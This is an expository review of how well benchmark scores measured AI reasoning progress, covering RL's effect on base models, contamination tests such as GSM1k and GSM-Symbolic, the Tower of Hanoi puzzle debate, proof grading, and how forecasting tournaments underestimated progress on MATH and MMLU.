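A rise from 10% to 75% could mean that the model gained a new ability, or that it already produced the right solution occasionally and now does so most of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right.

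Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model already had a 92% chance of solving it at least once, so training can raise the 256-attempt score by at most 8 percentage points. If training creates a new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model almost never solves, even with many attempts.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 Olympiad-level math problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They then tested it on other problems from the collection and on MATH.

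| Training updates | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The trained model was far better with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the base model matched it on MATH and did somewhat better on Omni-MATH, where its lead grew as training went on. Tests with other models, programming problems and questions about images showed the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

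The losses probably occur because training makes the model more likely to use approaches that have already worked. Other approaches become rarer, including some that would have solved a different problem. Yue and colleagues tried to restore the variety by making the trained model's choices more random. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems.

With so many attempts, lucky guesses are a serious concern. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 AIME problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and found a similar pattern in the other 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one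 for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

There is fairly strong evidence that short training runs on small models mainly make existing solutions more frequent, but the evidence is much weaker for the leading models. The run in the table had 450 updates on a model with 7 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 10,400 updates on a model with 671 billion. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model, and one of their results suggests that the training method matters. When they sampled 32 solutions per training question instead of 8, the trained model did slightly better when given many attempts, but still worse than the base model.

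*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The training formula suggests why the sequence could matter. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 solutions contains a correct one only about 0.16% of the time, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate on the hard problem to 1%, a group contains a correct solution about 15% of the time, and the model can start to learn from it. A long training run could therefore reach solutions that the original model would almost never have produced. A convincing demonstration would need to use the many-attempts test and show that the new solutions rest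 on sound reasoning.

Supporters of reinforcement learning can also object that the many-attempts test measures something few users want. A person who asks a question once gains a lot when the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 28%, and has no way to pick one correct answer out of 256. But in programming, where running tests can identify a correct answer, the base model's wider range may be worth more.

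DeepSeek's own view is fairly close to that of Yue and colleagues. It concluded that its base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation had unlocked it. The base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. It also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek said it had not added these on purpose. Some of R1-Zero's reasoning may therefore have come from reasoning already on the web.

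Base models had improved a great deal. In 2022 the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 1.5% on MATH, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is slightly smaller, scored 34.5% before any reinforcement learning. The test conditions differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 76.3%. A similar training run on the 2022 model would have produced very few correct solutions to reward.

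Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, can give the smaller model abilities it lacked, as long as the stronger model already has them. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given.

The records of 2026 don't settle whether reinforcement learning can do the same without a teacher. Between o1 and the models that came close to solving all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, companies changed their base models, training methods, test-time compute and harnesses, often all at once. Researchers would need the leading systems' base models to separate the effects of these changes, but companies such as OpenAI have not released theirs.

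## Did higher scores mean better reasoning?

A model can earn a high score without reasoning well if it saw the questions in training or reached the right answers by bad arguments. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers tested for these and other problems. They found that some small models did much worse on new questions and that some popular tests were faulty. The leading models mostly kept their scores when the questions were new, but irrelevant details and very long solutions still caused many errors.

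### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Benchmark questions and their answers circulate on the web, so they can easily end up in training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much this had inflated scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

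The two sets are hard to tell apart. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. The new set is therefore no harder, and a model that does clearly worse on it has probably benefited from some familiarity with GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
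|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Mistral 7B trained with Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop in score among more than 60 models. The strongest models showed almost no drop, and differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

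Leaked questions only partly explain the drops. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. These probabilities correlated only modestly with the drops. The model trained with Math-Shepherd, the automatic method for labelling steps, assigned the questions relatively low probabilities but still lost 7.2 points. The labels may have passed information about the solutions to the model. Other developers may have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

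The strong models may have kept their scores because they had learned the arithmetic well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues find this more likely than the alternative, that the models' developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully. Their best evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. A company is unlikely to clean the training data of only its largest model.

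### Contests held after training

GSM8K is easy, so its results may not carry over to contest mathematics. A new contest is a good check because existing models can't have trained on its problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Human contestants did better in 2025, but the models did worse. This suggests that the 2024 problems had leaked into training data, although each year has only 30 problems and what is hard for people may not be hard for models.

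The same comparison suggests that the gains from reasoning training were real. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts equal numbers of tokens, which let the ordinary models make more attempts. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 one. If their lead had come mainly from leaked answers, it should have shrunk on the newest problems.

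*MathArena* (2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025. It confirms that contamination had inflated scores on older tests, but also finds substantial progress on the new problems. New contests are an imperfect check because their problems often resemble old ones, so a model may recall a similar solution even if it has never seen the exact problem.

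### Changing the numbers and adding distractions

Another way to test for memorisation is to alter the questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. It also included versions with extra conditions and others with an irrelevant detail.

In one question, the solver has to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. In a harder version, the rate drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and any bill over $10 gets a 25% discount. The solver has to add $6, $7.50 and $10.50 to get $24, then take off a quarter to get $18.

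Irrelevant details are more likely to mislead models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant detail added |
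|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Smaller models lost several points, more from new numbers than from new names. Critics dispute even these losses, because Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three points, and critics who allowed for this found that the drops were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this finding follows from the critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

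*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test that counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. With the mildest change to the numbers, logical errors rose by six points for the small model Gemma 2 2B and by about one point for GPT-4o, but fell by two points for two other small models. Familiarity with the original numbers therefore seems to have helped some models, but not all of the small ones.

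The extra conditions separated the models much more clearly. They roughly halved the scores of Phi-3-mini and Gemma and lowered GPT-4o's by about seven points, but did not measurably lower o1-preview's. Reasoning training had apparently made o1-preview more reliable on longer problems, though o1-mini did little better than GPT-4o.

The irrelevant details lowered every model's score by more than statistical error can explain. In one question, the task is to work out what Liam pays for school supplies now, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

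Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, which goes further than their results show. School word problems rarely contain useless information, so a solver has some reason to assume that every detail matters. Some of the questions are also unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well leave out the donated items, as the models did. The study gives no human score for comparison. Still, nobody should subtract the small kiwis. GPT-5.5's mistakes in 2026 on the questions about slotted spoons and petrol stations also show that misleading details can cause newer models to fail.

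### Longer puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple caused a much bigger stir in June 2025, when they reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on long puzzles. The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

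Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and then scored near zero. Near the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Most of the models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

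Within days, Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version. Their finding about three pairs still stands, because that puzzle can be solved.

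Lawsen also argued that the models had reached limits on answer length. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that this can't explain failures at eight disks, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, so most of these failures were mistakes rather than decisions to save space.

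When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it. The test shows that they could produce a correct method, but not that they could carry out hundreds of moves without error.

A constant error rate per move can look like a collapse as the puzzle gets longer, just as it can when a model counts letters one by one in a long text. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake solves the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28%, the eight-disk puzzle 8% and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. The real models' errors were less regular. Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate doesn't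 predict.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, so the model did not have to write one long answer. It still did badly from about eight disks, so answer length could not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

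On river puzzles that have a solution, Gemini did far better than the earlier results would suggest. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and it had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings without separating a pair. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where the solver has to split pairs up and plan ahead.

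The puzzle results show that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out hundreds of exact steps without tools, but not that they were generally unable to reason. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs to test whether a model could follow the logic itself. That is a fair question about how models work, but someone who needs the puzzle solved would run a program.

### Right answers without valid proofs

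Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, as did the training of models such as DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore learn to find answers it can't justify. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested this on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. Models that did very well on the AIME did very badly on these proofs. In the first results, from March, every model averaged under 5% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, earned about a quarter.

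In the spring of 2025, high scores on answer-only contests were a poor guide to whether a model could write a proof. At that July's International Mathematical Olympiad, proofs by Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems earned 83% of the points, a gold-medal score. Petrov and colleagues had tested public models, not these systems, and on a contest with different problems and graders, so the figures don't measure the improvement of any one model. But they show that the weakness was not inherent to language models.

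### Faulty tests and helpful software

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always change its answer, but when the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Scores from before the correction, including the 40.7% from the end of 2025, may therefore be too low.

In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark), the automatic checks rejected some correct fixes. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Bad checks lower scores and leaked tasks raise them, and a score alone doesn't show which effect is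 larger.

A harness can change a score even more than faulty questions can. In the GSM1k study, a mathematics model from DeepSeek scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with a prompt that used different worked examples and a different answer format. Most of the gap probably arose because the grader for the standard prompt marked answers wrong if they did not follow the expected format.

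GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, or with the scores below 1% from the spring, because the conditions were the same. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's software, but comparing it with the spring scores would be misleading because it would credit the model with gains that came from the memory features.

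### From test scores to useful work

A benchmark question comes with everything the solver needs and a quick way to check the answer, but most paid work comes with neither. In 2025 METR, the research group that measures time horizons, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

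The programmers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help than newcomers would, and the tools date from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial is still a useful warning, because the models were already scoring well on programming tests and even their users misjudged whether the tools saved them time.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a 2026 study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps by the same amount.

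### Which doubts affect the pace?

Correcting for contamination reduces the measured pace of progress, but only slightly for the leading models on GSM8K. PaLM scored 56.5% in 2022 and GPT-4o scored 93.1% in 2024, a rise of 2.3 in log-odds. Using GPT-4o's score on the fresh questions lowers that rise by only 0.03. The reduction is larger for some small models. It is probably also larger for contests such as the 2024 AIME, where the leaked problems were harder and the leading models did worse on the next year's paper.

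Changes in the test harness can make progress look faster than it was, especially when a company tests a new model with the company's own settings and compares the result with an older model's standard score. Errors in the questions more often hold scores down, so until someone corrects them, progress may have been faster than the scores show.

The problems with distracting details, long puzzles and missing proofs affect what a score means much more than how fast scores rose. A model that scores 95% on GSM8K does not solve 95% of the arithmetic problems people meet in everyday life, because those come with irrelevant facts. But models also improved on the critics' own tests. With irrelevant details added, o1-preview scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, and the best score on graded proofs rose from under 5% to 83% in four months. AI was slower to produce useful work, which is a good reason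 to doubt forecasts that infer economic effects from test scores, but it doesn't excuse poor forecasts of the scores themselves.

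## What did forecasting tournaments predict, and how far off were they?

In 2021, paid forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. Forecasts made just after that result were more accurate over the following year, but participants in another large tournament still gave low odds to what AI systems achieved by 2024 and 2025.

### The contest of 2021

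In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, started a contest to predict AI progress. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Forecasters had until the end of September to submit probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later dates.

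Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two tested computer vision. In Something Something v2, the program has to name the action in short videos of people handling objects. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether the program can still identify small pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
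| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

On both MATH and MMLU, the result was far in the upper tail of the forecasters' combined distribution. They expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9% to about 13%, but it rose to about 50%. The MMLU forecast was only about ten points too low, so the result was in the tail as much because the distribution was too narrow as because its centre was too low. The two vision results were within the range that forecasters considered plausible, and they overestimated progress on adversarial images.

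The later MATH forecasts from 2021 turned out even worse.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score by then | Shortfall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 2.2 |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% | At least 1.6 |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 97.3% | At least 3.5 |

Minerva's 50.3% was within two points of the score forecasters had predicted for three years later. In 2021, Steinhardt had found their forecasts surprisingly bold. He wrote that he would be "super-impressed" by a score of 80%, and that reaching it by 2028, as the forecasters' trend implied, seemed wild to him. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024.

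### Was the contest a fair test?

*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, discussed what people should and should not conclude from the miss. One reason for caution is that Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the previous record at 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

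Much of the size of the first miss was therefore due to chance. But the forecasters had considered such a jump very unlikely at any time that year, and a different deadline would not have made their forecasts for 2023 or 2025 accurate.

Hypermind's software may have made forecasters look more confident than they were, because it limited how wide a distribution could be on at least some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant who published his predictions, reached that limit on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% credible interval would have included the result if the software had been less restrictive. On MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he thought it 90% likely that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

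A separate forecast avoided these problems. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group could draw any distribution it liked. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that any system would score above 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score in 2022. Samotsvety made no forecast for 2022, but one consistent with its 2026 forecast would presumably have given that score a much lower probability. Poor software and a lack of effort therefore can't explain the whole miss.

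### The second round

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for June 2023 on 17 July 2022, about two weeks after Minerva's release. He compared them with new forecasts from Hypermind and with those on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a crowd forecast.

The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 59% chance to a higher score. The MMLU result of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU, where his error was larger. Metaculus users were slightly more optimistic than he was on both tests, and he judged that they did slightly better overall.

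Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, so they could read Steinhardt's reasoning before they finished. Their MMLU forecast was again far too low, and the actual result fell far outside their final distribution. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own forecasts. He pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give about 74.2%. On MATH, Hypermind did better than Steinhardt, with a narrower distribution that still contained the result. He ranked Hypermind last overall because a calibrated forecaster should rarely miss by so much, and Hypermind had now done so on three of its four MATH and MMLU forecasts.

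MATH was easier to forecast in the second round. Forecasters had already seen the jump to 50.3%, and the score then rose by only 0.8 in log-odds, compared with 2.6 the year before. MMLU did not become easier in the same way, since its score rose at least as much in the second year as in the first.

Two good results are also weak evidence of calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both results fall in the middle half of the distributions only a quarter of the time, and one who always gave very wide distributions would see this more often. Steinhardt acknowledges the small sample but adds that his published reasoning also held up fairly well.

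For MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible improvements and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. He roughly estimates that about 11 points came from GPT-4's greater size and better training, and 8 from fine-tuning that taught it to write solutions in clear steps. He subtracts a point because GPT-4's fine-tuning used less mathematical text than Minerva's. These are guesses, because OpenAI published few details of GPT-4's training. He also admits forgetting that larger models usually train on more data.

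Steinhardt had thought that a better way than majority vote to choose among answers might add 8 points or more. That happened too, when Lightman and colleagues used a verifier to reach 78.2%, but the contest excluded this score because they had trained the verifier on data the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the MATH forecasts would have looked more cautious. For MMLU, Steinhardt correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models but slightly underestimated how much they would help.

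One reader of his results had taken part in Hypermind's contest and knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, so he did not forecast that question. Another reader objected that prediction markets should welcome inside information, and a third replied that using it would break a promise to the company. The public forecasts therefore left out a result that some people already knew.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses the contest to argue for regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. It also concludes that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record on earlier questions, kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt's data can't support the claim about researchers, because his first-year impression of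 them came from hallway conversations, not recorded forecasts. He suggests that they did better later partly because they made a proper effort. The people who chose to register a forecast may also have been better informed than those who didn't.

### What Metaculus users expected later

Metaculus users could change their forecasts as news arrived, so their final forecasts are much less impressive than they look. In Metaculus's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), the final median was 95.1% and the result was 94.8%. But o1 had reached 94.8% in September 2024, more than three months before the question closed, so forecasters then mainly had to judge whether another system would beat it by the end of the year.

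The crowd's final forecast for June 2023 in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was a little too high. The middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, just above the result of 69.6%. The median forecast for the question's last date was 97.2%, almost exactly the 97.3% that DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January 2025. Metaculus closed the question on 29 June 2025 and scheduled its resolution for 29 August.

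A companion question, Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, copied Hypermind's rules. A score counted only if the developers had reported it publicly and had not trained the model specifically on MMLU's data. For June 2023, Metaculus reported a final crowd median of 86.6%, with the middle half of the distribution between 85.6% and 87.9%. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March, so this forecast too probably reflected the current record more than it predicted future progress.

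Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which compares a forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over the range of possible answers. An even spread earns zero. The crowd earned 49.4 for MMLU in June 2023 and 55.3 for the MATH question that closed in January 2025, but only 7.1 for MATH in June 2023. That low score somewhat weakens Steinhardt's praise for the crowd. He judged its forecast from a single day in July 2022, while the baseline score also includes later forecasts.

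Crowds on Metaculus have also expected too much of AI on some questions. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of the site's AI Progress Tournament, which asked about a wider range of measures. If a crowd is calibrated, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of its forecast distributions. Across all the questions, the analysis found no significant departure from this pattern, and so no general tendency to expect too much or too little.

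That is less reassuring than it seems, because overestimates on some subjects can cancel out underestimates on others. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, another version of the analysis, also notes that when forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic, with results more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. With perfect calibration, four times as many results would fall in the second range as in the first. The test may have had too few questions to detect the problem.

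### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022, while Steinhardt's second round was under way. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest had expertise in at least one of these subjects.

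*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first gave their own forecasts, then debated the questions in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022.

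Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses a worry about such incentives, which is that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. This matters for the tournament's long-range questions but not for those about benchmark scores in 2024, which had answers within two years.

When the first results came in, AI had again done better than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY, one of the tests, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

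| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

### What a probability of 9.3% means

Superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching the Olympiad gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts gave them 8.6%. AI systems did reach it, so the forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups therefore did very badly on this question, the experts slightly less so.

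The Institute's summary does not define the 9.3% figure for MATH. The most natural reading is that superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to a score at least as high as the real one, because a benchmark score can take so many values that the chance of any exact one is tiny. If this inference is right, the result was at about the 91st percentile of their distribution.

A rough check supports this. Steinhardt reports that the tournament's AI experts had a median forecast of 80% for MATH in 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. On a bell curve with those values, there is a 21.4% chance of a score of about 87% or higher. A record of 87% is plausible for the middle of 2024, after the record had been at least 69.6% for a year and before o1 scored 94.8%. If the tournament had used o1's score, the experts' probability would have been only about 5%. The check treats the experts as one forecaster, but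 the Institute may have combined their individual probabilities differently.

A single result with a 9.3% probability would not prove much, since calibrated forecasters see such results about once in 11 questions. The four results together are stronger evidence, because each outcome fell in a part of the superforecasters' distribution to which they had given 20.1% or less. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would see this happen about 0.16% of the time. For the experts, the limit is 43.5% instead of 20.1%, and a calibrated group would see four such results about 3.6% of the time.

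But AI benchmark results are not independent. If the four results always moved together, the chances would be about 20% and 44%. The true chances are somewhere between these figures and the ones that assume independence. The superforecasters probably misunderstood AI progress, while the experts may have been partly unlucky.

### Warnings that the forecasters had

Some XPT participants knew that Hypermind's forecast had been too low. One cited the gap between the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result, and added, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

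In the first stage, which ended around July 2022 for most superforecasters, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt suggests that many of them had not taken Minerva into account, perhaps because they ran short of time. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, possibly just because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably by October, but these were still too low.

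In August 2023, before anyone knew the 2024 scores, Steinhardt used the latest Metaculus forecasts to judge the final XPT forecasts. The superforecasters' own forecasts implied a 5% chance that each score would exceed their 95th percentile. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of this for MATH and 50% for MMLU. They gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that the MMLU score would.

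This method uses one forecast to grade another, and it seems to have made the superforecasters look slightly worse than they were. If the Institute's figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, the superforecasters put those chances at 9.3% and 7.2%, so both results fell just inside their 95th percentile. But Steinhardt had the order right, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on both tests.

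### Accuracy on the other questions

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the whole tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. On these, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

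The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. They also expected faster progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

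The Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which favour simple rules.

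Neither rule would have worked well for MATH in 2022. Just before Minerva, the record had been flat at about 7%, so both rules would have predicted about 7% for June 2023. Just after Minerva, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3%, and the rule that extends the past year's rise in log-odds would have predicted about 93%. The actual result was 69.6%. Trend extrapolation requires a longer and steadier record than is available for a new benchmark.

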